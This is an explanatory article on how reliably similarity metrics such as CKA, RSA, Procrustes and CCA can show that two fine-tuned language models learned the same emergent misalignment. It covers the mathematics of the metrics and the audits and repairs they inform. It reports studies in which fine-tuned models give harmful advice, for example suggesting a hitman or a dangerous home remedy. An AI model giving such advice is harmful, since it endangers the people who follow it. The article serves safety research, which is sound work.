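# How reliable are similarity metrics for deciding that two models learned the same misalignment?

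## What "the same misalignment" means and how similarity is scored

Representational similarity metrics score how similar the internal workings of two neural networks are. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records their activations (the numbers a layer computes for each input) and reduces the two records to one number. Neuroscientists use such scores to compare brain areas and species, and machine-learning researchers use them to compare layers, training runs and architectures. In AI safety, the scores also seem to offer a quick way to tell whether the same thing went wrong inside two language models that have both started to behave badly. The answer depends on what counts as "the same thing" and on what the scores compute.

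### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Developers usually adapt a language model to a new purpose by fine-tuning, which means training a copy of an existing model, the base model, further on a smaller dataset. The resulting copy is called a fine-tune. *LoRA* (2021) introduced an efficient way to do this, called low-rank adaptation. It freezes the base model's weights and adds small trainable matrices to each layer, so that a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The rank $r$ is usually much smaller than the layer's width. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method can cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold. Two fine-tunes made this way from the same base model share all their original weights and differ only in the added matrices.

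Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In the original case, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the data had explicitly asked for it.

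The standard test uses eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Betley and colleagues sample answers, have GPT-4o score each one for harm from 0 to 100, and use a similar judge to discard incoherent answers.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, later produced the same effect by fine-tuning one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on harmful medical advice and another on risky financial advice. In one medical training example, a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and the reply prescribes a dangerous home remedy. They then gave both models 168 prompts from outside the training domains, eight times each. The medical model gave coherent but misaligned answers 26.8% of the time and the financial model 34.5%. Betley and colleagues' examples of such answers include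 advising someone who is tired of their husband to hire a hitman.

The domain of the training data seems to matter little. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. All the sets of wrong answers caused a similar degree of broad misalignment.

### Why an auditor would care about the cause

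An auditor comparing the medical and financial models would like to know whether their misalignment has the same cause. If so, one detector might flag both models and one repair might fix both. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Pruning a sparse set of weights identified using one harmful domain often reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on a different domain too.

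But an auditor who wrongly assumes that two models' misalignment has a common cause, and reuses one model's repair on the other, can make the misalignment worse. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice and got misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. They then tried to repair the model by ablation, removing the part of its activations that lay along a vector associated with misaligned answers. With a vector extracted from the medical model itself, the rate fell to 1.30%. With a vector extracted from a fine-tune of the same base model on insecure code, it rose to 15.28%, more than three times the original rate.

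Theory does not yet settle which outcome to expect. Betley and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that the same internal features drive many harmful behaviours across models, and they cite several later studies in support of it. They still list the cause of emergent misalignment as an open question.

### Five claims behind one phrase

Someone who says that the medical and financial fine-tunes have "the same misalignment" may mean any of five things. Each claim would justify more confidence in a shared detector or repair than the one before it, but none follows from the previous one.

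The weakest sense of "the same misalignment" is *same behaviour*, meaning that both models give harmful answers to the same sorts of unrelated questions at comparable rates. Even this is harder to establish than it looks, because matching rates may partly reflect how the training and scoring were set up. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is a benchmark that measures eight misaligned behaviours and pairs each harmful training set with a matched benign one. It cites earlier findings that fine-tuned models can be misaligned in qualitatively different ways, and that the measured rate shifts substantially when researchers re-score identical outputs with a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the behaviour itself is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

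Two models have *similar representations* when their corresponding layers arrange the same inputs in a similar way. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that models with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations, and that representations that look similar can still lead to different outputs. Two models' outputs may also agree only because the test inputs are easy, as unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

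A *similar misalignment direction* is a narrower matter. To find the direction in one model, Haseeb and Tahir take a misaligned and an aligned response to each of $N$ prompts, average the layer's activations over the tokens of each response, and then average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_i^{\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_i^{\text{aligned}}\right)$$

The cosine of the angle between two models' vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Two fine-tunes of one base model could have very similar representations overall and still have a low cosine, because a score over a whole layer combines everything its activations encode, including topic, grammar and language, while the direction isolates one contrast. In the Olmo fine-tunes of Li and colleagues, the directions from medical advice and from insecure code had an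 average cosine of −0.04, although directions from different kinds of bad advice tend to converge. The vector is also an imperfect marker of misalignment, because aligned and misaligned responses may differ in style and content as well.

*Same components* means that the same parts of the network contribute to the harmful behaviour in both models. These models are transformers, which build up their activations by adding together the outputs of many parts. Some of these parts are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Different heads can add the same vector, so a shared direction does not show which parts produced it. To find those parts, Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far the base model's activations moved toward the misalignment direction. The same three heads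 ranked among the top five in the medical model, the financial model and a third model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports.

The strongest claim is that a part has an *interchangeable causal role* in the two models. A head can matter in both models but do different things in each, and Haseeb and Tahir cite evidence that the circuits for different tasks overlap substantially. The test is to move a part's activations from one model (the donor) into the other (the target) and see whether the behaviour survives. When Haseeb and Tahir did this with their three heads, the donor's activations restored part or all of the effect that the target's own heads had on its preference for misaligned responses. They conclude that the heads are partially interchangeable, but that this does not establish identical computation.

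Two models share a mechanism in the strict sense only if they have common components and the corresponding components play interchangeable causal roles. Similarity scores directly compare representations and can support the stronger claims only by inference.

### From activations to a matrix

Before computing any score, a researcher has to choose a probe set, the list of inputs on which to compare the two models. If the probe set has $n$ inputs and a layer of the first model has $p$ units, the layer's representation is an $n \times p$ matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per unit. The second model's matrix $Y$ has rows for the same inputs in the same order, but it may have a different number of columns.

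A language model's layer computes a vector for every token (roughly, a word or word fragment), so researchers must also choose which tokens to use. Li and colleagues, for instance, recorded activations at the final token of the prompt and also averages over the tokens of the response. Either would give one row per prompt, but the resulting matrices would differ.

A similarity score depends on the probe set. A score computed on medical questions describes how similarly two models represent medical questions, and it may not hold for questions about ruling the world.

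The researcher then centers each matrix by subtracting each column's mean over the probe set, so that every column sums to zero. This removes any constant vector that a model adds to all its activations and keeps only the differences between inputs. The formulas below assume centered matrices, except for RSA, which works from distances and gives the same result either way.

### Four scores

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, became popular through Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Its linear form is

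$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an equivalent description that may be easier to picture. For each model, write out the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating or reflecting a representation, or multiplying all of it by one positive number, leaves the score unchanged, and centering takes care of constant shifts.

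Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different random starting points and tested whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best measure based on canonical correlation, though the difference mostly disappeared on transformers. This is a good reason to use CKA for matching layers across separately trained networks, but the experiment did not test whether CKA can help determine why two copies of one network misbehave.

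Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It tabulates the distance between every pair of inputs within each model and then correlates the two tables:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\text{corr}\left(D_X, D_Y\right),\qquad D_X(i,j)=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,\quad i<j$$

Here $x_i$ is the row for input $i$. The correlation is usually Spearman's, which depends only on the rank order of the distances. With Euclidean distance, RSA is unaffected by shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and any other distortion that keeps the distances in the same order. Other distances give it different properties, so "RSA" names a family of scores.

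The Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating or reflecting one representation to fit the other as well as possible:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A lower distance means the representations are more alike. The distance still depends on scale, so researchers often first divide each centered matrix by its Frobenius norm, $\lVert X\rVert_F$ or $\lVert Y\rVert_F$. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) showed that such distances obey the triangle inequality, so if models A and B are both close to C, they cannot be far from each other. The usual versions of CKA, RSA and canonical correlation lack this guarantee, which matters when researchers group suspect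 models by comparing each with one known bad reference.

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, is the most permissive of the four. It looks for a weighted sum of the units in $X$ and a weighted sum of the units in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible, then for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This gives a list of correlations $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$, and a common summary is their mean square,

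$$\text{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2$$

with $p$ the width of the narrower layer. CCA does not change under any invertible linear transformation, which includes stretching some directions and shrinking others. The freedom comes at a price. Kornblith and colleagues proved that, once a layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs, a score with this property gives the same value for every representation of full rank. Language-model layers often have thousands of units, so CCA needs a probe set of many thousands before it can tell anything apart.

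CKA, for its part, amounts to a version of CCA that weights each direction by how much variance it carries.

Whether a score should ignore a transformation depends on the models. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes shifts, uniform scalings, rotations and reflections as nuisance transformations, which should not count as differences, for both CKA and the Procrustes distance. This is sensible for networks trained separately, because the numbering of their units is arbitrary. But Klabunde and colleagues note that treating rotated representations as equivalent makes no sense when the axes already have fixed meanings. Two fine-tunes of one base model start with the same units in the same positions, so any rotation of one relative to the other comes from fine-tuning, and both scores discard it.

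### A worked example with three inputs

A case small enough to do by hand shows how far the scores can part. Let the probe set have three inputs and let each model's layer have a single unit, with activations

$$X=(1,\,0,\,-1),\qquad Y=(1,\,-1,\,0)$$

Both columns already sum to zero. In $X$ the first and third inputs are farthest apart, with the second between them. In $Y$ the first and second are farthest apart, with the third between them.

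For CKA, $Y^\top X = 1\cdot 1+(-1)\cdot 0+0\cdot(-1)=1$, while $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ are both 2. The score is $1^2/(2\cdot 2)=0.25$.

For RSA, the distances in the order first–second, first–third, second–third are (1, 2, 1) in $X$ and (2, 1, 1) in $Y$. Replacing distances with ranks, with ties sharing their average rank, gives (1.5, 3, 1.5) and (3, 1.5, 1.5). The correlation between the two lists of ranks is −0.5.

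To compute the Procrustes distance, we first divide each vector by its length, $\sqrt2$. Aligning a single number can only keep or flip its sign, and keeping it fits better here. The inner product of the normalised vectors is 0.5, so the distance is $\sqrt{1+1-2\cdot 0.5}=1$. CCA finds only one correlation, 0.5, and its square is 0.25.

| Score | Range | Changes that leave it the same | Value here |
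|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.25 |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | −1 to 1 | the same, and any change that keeps distances in order | −0.5 |
| Procrustes distance (centered, normalised) | 0 (identical) to 1.41 | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1 |
| CCA (mean square) | 0 to 1 | shift, any invertible linear transformation | 0.25 |

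The CKA score indicates a weak resemblance and the RSA score indicates disagreement. Both are correct, because they compare different things. CKA compares inner products, which depend on where each input lies relative to the centre of the data. The two tables of inner products overlap in only one nonzero entry, that of the first input with itself, which accounts for the entire score of 0.25. RSA compares distances between pairs of inputs, and its score is negative because the pair farthest apart in $X$ is tied for closest in $Y$. CKA, CCA and the normalised Procrustes distance differ less than they seem to, because for layers with a single unit all three are functions of the same correlation, 0.5. They carry different information only in wider layers.

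It is also hard to say whether 0.25 is low. Two centered vectors over three inputs that point in random directions have an average CKA of 0.5, so these two are less alike than chance by that standard. Small changes to the set-up also change the scores. If we drop the third input and center again, $X$ and $Y$ become (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1), and CKA rises to 1. The same would happen with any two single-unit layers, as long as each layer's activation differs between the two inputs. If we instead keep all three inputs and give each model a second unit whose centered activations are not a multiple of the first unit's, CCA is always 1, because two such units span every possible set of centered activations over three inputs.

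Different implementations of the same similarity score may give different values. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the CKA code in five published repositories and needed 12 different names to tell the variants apart. The variants gave very different scores on the same pair of datasets, and no simple rescaling converted one into another. Some versions report the arccosine of CKA, which would turn the 0.25 above into an angle of about 75.5 degrees. Others correct for small samples with a formula that divides by $n-3$, so it is undefined for three inputs.

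In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) write that similar geometry implies "Potentially, not very much" about similar function, then work out what it does imply. They take a target, which is one number per input that somebody might want to read off the layer, such as how harmful a prompt is. They fit the best linear readout of that target from $X$ and another from $Y$, with a penalty on large weights, and measure how well the two readouts agree. Linear CKA equals this agreement, normalised, when averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated from one input to the next. If the penalty is on the readout's activity instead of its weights, the same average gives CCA. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average, but they can also be close on average when the distance is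 not small.

An auditor usually has one target in mind, and the average can be misleading about that target. In the three-input example, the readouts from $X$ and $Y$ agree moderately for a target that separates the first input from the other two, (2, −1, −1), with a cosine of 0.5. For a target that separates the second input from the third, (0, 1, −1), the cosine is −0.5. The CKA score is 0.25 in both cases.

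## What the formulas can and cannot register

The average behind CKA covers every possible target but gives far more weight to those that follow the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. Writing CKA in terms of principal components makes this weighting explicit and shows how two fine-tunes that learned unrelated things can still score close to 1.

### CKA weights components by their variance

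A principal component has two parts: a direction in activation space, and a pattern over the probe set that records how far each input lies along that direction. Let $u_i$ be the pattern of the $i$-th component of $X$, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance that the component carries (up to a constant factor, which cancels). Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. Each model's table of inner products is then a weighted sum over its components:

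$$XX^\top=\sum_i \lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top,\qquad YY^\top=\sum_j \mu_j\,v_jv_j^\top$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables. The inner product of $u_iu_i^\top$ and $v_jv_j^\top$ is $(u_i^\top v_j)^2$, and the patterns within one model are perpendicular to each other, so the cosine becomes

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

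This form holds for linear CKA on any two centered representations. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) use it to interpret their results in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*. Each pair of components is weighted by the product of their variances. If the first component carries nearly all the variance in both models, the other terms become negligible and CKA tends to $(u_1^\top v_1)^2$, the squared cosine between the two first patterns. Nguyen and colleagues studied very deep or wide image networks that come close to this limit because a few images dominate the first component.

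Suppose two models share one component with variance 100, and each also has 1,000 components of variance 1 that match nothing in the other. About 91% of each model's variance is unrelated to the other's, but their CKA is still $100^2/(100^2+1{,}000)$, or about 0.91.

The Procrustes distance behaves differently. For centered representations scaled to norm 1 it equals $\sqrt{2-2s}$, where

$$s=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

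Some researchers report $s$ directly as a Procrustes similarity, as in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which compares numerical representations of scientific articles. The numerator of $s$ is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$, while the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, so small singular values make up a smaller share of CKA's numerator. In the example above, $s$ is $100/1{,}100$, or 0.09, about as far from the CKA score as possible.

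Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, showed the same difference by optimisation. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its score against a reference dataset. When they maximised the Procrustes score, the noise took on the reference's second component fairly early. When they maximised CKA, the noise took on that component only once the score was already high. They also optimised both scores together to see which combinations were possible. On the dataset they tested, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

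A CKA score close enough to 1 does force a small Procrustes mismatch, however. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that if $X$ is no wider than $Y$, then after one overall rescaling $\tau$ of $X$,

$$\min_Q \lVert Y-\tau XQ\rVert_F^2\;\le\;\sqrt{2r\,(1-\text{CKA})}\;\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F$$

Here $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $r$ is the rank of the difference between the two tables of inner products after they are put on the same scale. The right-hand side is zero when CKA is exactly 1 and otherwise grows with $r$, which can be as large as the sum of the two layers' widths. In the example with 1,000 unmatched components, $r$ is 2,000 and the actual mismatch equals the bound. Even a CKA score of 0.99 may therefore guarantee very little about how closely two wide layers match.

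A high Procrustes similarity does not always imply a high CKA score either, even if it does on one dataset. If we swap the roles in the example, so that the models share the 1,000 small components and each has its own component with variance 100, the two values swap, with $s$ at 0.91 and CKA at 0.09. CKA is higher than $s$ when the models differ in many small components, and lower when they differ in a few large ones.

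### Two fine-tunes of one base model

Two fine-tunes inherit their largest components from the same base model, so they are likely to resemble the lenient case. Suppose the base model's table of inner products has three nonzero eigenvalues, 10, 5 and 2. Each fine-tune keeps these three components and adds one with eigenvalue 1, along a direction in activation space that the base model does not use. Each new component's pattern is perpendicular to the base model's patterns and to the pattern the other fine-tune adds.

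The three base components match perfectly and contribute $10^2+5^2+2^2=129$ to the numerator. The new components contribute nothing. Each model's table has a squared norm of $129+1$, so

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{129}{\sqrt{130}\,\sqrt{130}}=\frac{129}{130}\approx 0.992$$

The two fine-tunes share only what they inherited from the base model. Subtracting the base model's activations from each fine-tune's leaves the activation shifts. CKA on those shifts is 0, because each table of inner products now contains only the new component and the two tables are perpendicular.

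The changes would have to be very large to show up clearly in the full activations. If each new component has size $t$ instead of 1, the score is $129/(129+t^2)$. It falls to 0.5 only when $t$ reaches 11.4, where each fine-tune's new component is larger than the largest one in the base model. The Procrustes distance is more sensitive, but it also mostly reflects the base model. For changes of size 1, $s$ is $17/18$ and the distance is 0.33 out of a maximum of 1.41. RSA has a similar weakness because the squared distance between two inputs is also a sum over components, and the large components usually determine the order of the distances.

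The calculation assumes that fine-tuning only adds components. Real fine-tuning also modifies existing ones, which adds cross terms to the formula, so 0.992 illustrates the problem but does not predict the score for any particular pair of models.

Another limitation of CKA is that its formula contains only the patterns over inputs, not the directions in activation space. The score therefore depends on which inputs a change affects and by how much, but not on which vector the model adds to their activations. The table below varies the pattern and the direction separately, using the same base model and changes of size 1.

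| The two fine-tunes' changes | CKA, full activations | Procrustes distance | CKA, changes alone | Cosine between the added directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different patterns, perpendicular directions | 0.992 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Different patterns, same direction | 0.992 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Same pattern, perpendicular directions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same pattern, same direction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
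| Same shift on every input, perpendicular directions | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

In the third row, the same prompts affect both models equally, but each model changes along a different vector. CKA is 1 even when computed only on the changes, but removing the first model's vector from the second model would not undo the second model's change. An auditor who wants to reuse such a repair needs to compare the vectors' directions.

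The last row describes fine-tunes that add one constant vector to every activation. Centering removes the vector, so such a fine-tune would be identical to its base model by CKA, RSA, the Procrustes distance and CCA. If CKA is computed only on the changes in activations, centering reduces them all to zero and CKA is undefined, because it becomes zero divided by zero.

### When one group of inputs moves

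Fine-tuning might also move some inputs a long way and leave others where they were. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to linear CKA. They take a centered representation $X$ and make a copy of it. In the copy, a subset $S$ containing a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs stays in place, and all other inputs move a distance $c$ along a single direction. As $c$ grows without limit, the CKA score between the original and the copy tends to

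$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\big\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\big[\lVert x\rVert^2\big]}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{d},\qquad d=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The result follows from the variance-weighted form of CKA. When $c$ is large, a single component dominates the copy, and its pattern depends only on which inputs moved. CKA then measures how strongly the original representation already varied along that pattern.

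The first factor depends only on the share of inputs that stayed in place, and is small when that share is small. The second factor compares the squared length of the average activation in $S$ with the average squared length over all inputs. It is close to 0 if the inputs in $S$ are scattered evenly around the centre, and larger if they already formed a cluster to one side. In the third factor, $d$ is the participation ratio, a measure of the effective number of dimensions. $d$ is 1 if one direction carries all the variance, and equals the layer's width if every direction carries the same amount.

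The limit does not depend on the direction of the movement, so a low score need not mean that the networks function differently. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the movement has no effect on anything the network computes. Davari and colleagues also consider two groups of inputs separated by a flat boundary. One group can move away from the other so that the same boundary separates them with the same margin, even though CKA falls to the same limit.

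A single outlier is enough. Moving every input but one is equivalent, after centering, to moving that one input the opposite way, so the theorem covers the case where $S$ contains one input. Take 10,000 inputs, an outlier whose squared length was average before it moved, and an effective dimension of 25. The limit is

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\cdot 1\cdot\sqrt{25}\approx 0.0005$$

The two representations agree on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs, and the score indicates that they are unrelated.

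This is a limit for infinite distance, and with a large probe set the outlier must be very far out before it lowers CKA much. If it moves along a direction that the layer does not otherwise use, it must be about 45 times as far out as a typical activation before CKA falls to 0.7. The required distance is proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so a smaller probe set is more sensitive to an outlier. With 168 inputs, the number of prompts that Haseeb and Tahir used to test their fine-tunes, about six times the typical distance would be enough.

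An outlier input that two models share gives both the same dominant component and pushes the similarity score towards 1, however much the models differ on the remaining inputs. Fine-tunes of one base model could easily inherit such an outlier.

Davari and colleagues prove these results for linear CKA. They expect similar results for versions of CKA that use nonlinear measures of similarity between inputs, but with transformations other than straight-line movement.

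### Few inputs and many units

Standard CKA is also biased upward when there are few inputs and many units. The inner product of an input's activations with themselves is never negative, so the diagonals of the two tables agree automatically. With few inputs, the diagonal makes up a large part of each table.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation, taken from earlier statistical work, for the score between two unrelated matrices of random numbers. For $n$ inputs and widths $p_1$ and $p_2$ it is

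$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{p_1p_2}{\sqrt{\left(p_1^2+(n+1)p_1\right)\left(p_2^2+(n+1)p_2\right)}}$$

If both layers have width $p$, this simplifies to $p/(p+n+1)$. With 168 inputs and 2,048 units, two sets of pure noise would score about 0.92. Getting the score below 0.05 would take almost 39,000 inputs.

The approximation assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, which makes it a worst case. If most of the variance lies along a few directions, the same calculation holds with the effective dimension in place of the width. With an effective dimension of 25, unrelated activations on 168 inputs would score about 0.13. An auditor therefore has to estimate the size of the bias from the activations, because the model's architecture is not enough to determine it.

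The usual remedy is a debiased version of the score, which removes the diagonal's contribution. With $X_i$ for the row of input $i$ in the centered matrix, *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* writes it out as

$$H_{XY}=\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2-\frac{n}{n-2}\sum_i\lVert X_i\rVert^2\lVert Y_i\rVert^2+\frac{\lVert X\rVert_F^2\,\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}{(n-1)(n-2)},\qquad \text{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{H_{XY}}{\sqrt{H_{XX}H_{YY}}}$$

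The first term of $H_{XY}$ is the numerator of standard CKA. The second subtracts the products of squared lengths on the diagonal, and the third corrects for centering with the same data. The score now ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 indicates no more agreement than expected by chance, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. $H_{XY}$ is unbiased up to a constant factor, but the ratio as a whole need not be.

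Murphy and colleagues tested standard and debiased CKA on image-recognition networks and fMRI and MEG recordings of human brain activity. They compared each network's layers with the recordings, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer corresponded to the images people had seen, and repeated the comparison. Standard CKA was only slightly higher on the true fMRI data than on the shuffled fMRI data, and no higher on the true MEG data than on the shuffled MEG data. Debiased CKA was about 0 on the shuffled data and the true MEG data, and slightly positive on the true fMRI data.

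Neither debiasing nor a shuffled comparison corrects for the shared base model. Both check whether two layers respond to the same inputs in related ways, and two copies of one model do so before any fine-tuning. In the example with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 2, a debiased score on a large probe set without outliers would still be about 0.992.

### The same features, arranged differently

CKA can also understate how similar two networks are. Many researchers think neural networks represent more features (properties of the input, such as its topic or tone) than they have units, by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. This is called superposition. Two networks can represent the same features but arrange them differently among their units, which can lower their CKA score.

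Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived the effect on the scores. They write a layer's activations as $y=Az$, where $z$ lists the values of $n$ features and $A$ is a matrix that packs them into $m$ units, with $m<n$. They assume that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With many inputs, linear CKA between two networks that share all their features then tends to

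$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(G_a^2)\operatorname{Tr}(G_b^2)}},\qquad G_a=A_a^\top A_a,\quad G_b=A_b^\top A_b$$

A version of RSA that correlates inner products has the same limit. The expression depends only on the two packings, not on the features. If the packings are random and independent, the score is roughly $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Two networks that pack the same 10,000 features into 1,000 units this way would score about 0.09.

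Compression need not lose any information, because all of a network's features can often be recovered from its activations if only a few are active on any one input. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that some pairs of networks with identical features had lower CKA scores than pairs that shared only some of their features, because the features in the identical pairs were packed more tightly.

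One response is to recover the features before comparing them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features from a long list. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) tested this on toy models with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons, trained from different random starting points. Two models arranged even their shared features differently across their neurons, and a score based on matching individual neurons was low on the raw activations. On the recovered features, the score rose substantially for the models with 16 and 32 neurons, and approached 1 for those with 32, which represented nearly all the features. Liu and colleagues report that, on larger pretrained models, measures related to CKA also showed higher agreement on recovered features than on raw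 activations.

Liu and colleagues note that their calculation for random packings does not cover networks with related packings. Fine-tunes of one base model are an example, since they start with the same features in the same directions. Superposition is therefore mainly a reason to distrust low scores between separately trained models. It may still matter when comparing only the changes from fine-tuning, if two fine-tunes pack the same new features differently.

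### What a readout can and cannot tell

Harvey and colleagues interpret CKA as average agreement between linear readouts. This links the score to function, because later layers may rely on what they can read out. But the interpretation assumes that a target's values are uncorrelated across inputs, which is unrealistic for harmfulness because similar prompts are usually similarly harmful.

For a single target $z$, the agreement between the two readouts is proportional to $z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z$. Harvey and colleagues show that the best and worst agreement over all targets of length 1 are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a symmetric version of the matrix in the middle. In the example of the two fine-tunes, these are 100 and 0. Agreement is highest when the target is the base model's largest component. One target with zero agreement is the pattern that the first fine-tune added, because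 the first fine-tune's readout reproduces it while the second's gives zero for every input. If that pattern marks the prompts on which the first model has become harmful, the models do not agree at all on the target that matters most to an auditor, even though the normalised average is still 0.992.

Harvey and colleagues also prove that, for suitably normalised representations, close readouts guarantee a small Procrustes distance only if the difference between the two tables of inner products is concentrated in a few components. With 1,000 small unmatched components, as in the earlier example, readouts can agree closely on average even though the Procrustes distance is near its maximum.

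A network may not use the information that a readout can extract from it. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hayne and colleagues that common similarity scores can track what a linear readout could extract more closely than what the network uses.

### Why activations do not determine function

Networks that compute exactly the same function can have very different activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study a network simple enough for exact proofs, with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so that its output is $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged but multiplies the hidden activations by $Q$. This freedom let them choose weights that solved the task while the hidden activations traced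 the shape of an elephant.

This freedom shrinks if the network must meet further conditions. The solutions to a task that have the smallest total weights all share one table of inner products, which depends only on the training data. Braun and colleagues also show that a network must use such task-specific representations for its output to be robust to noise in its weights, but not for it to be robust to noise in its inputs. Their proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, but simulations of nonlinear networks gave similar results. A similarity score may therefore reflect the task if training favors small weights or robustness to weight noise.

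Yamins and Nayebi give an example in which CKA fails completely. Two networks compute the same function from the same two hidden features, which have equal variance and perpendicular patterns. Network A contains $M$ copies of the first feature and one of the second, and network B contains one copy of the first and $M$ of the second. Each divides a duplicated feature's output weight equally among its copies, so the outputs are identical. Linear regression can also predict either network's hidden activations perfectly from the other's. The CKA score is

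$$\text{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that "low raw CKA by itself proves little". They show that the score recovers if each distinct feature gets one equal vote, but finding the distinct features in a large language model is much harder than in their example.

Symmetries in the data can have a similar effect. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows that these symmetries produce families of functionally equivalent representations that are not rotations of one another and so have different tables of inner products.

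Two models can also have identical activations at a layer but compute different functions. A layer's activations do not include the weights of later layers, so two models could represent harmful requests identically at one layer, and one could refuse while the other complies. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a related result about training the head, the final linear layer that turns activations into scores for each possible output. For one training example, the gradient for the head's weights is the product of the activations entering the head and the error, which is the difference between the predicted and the correct output.

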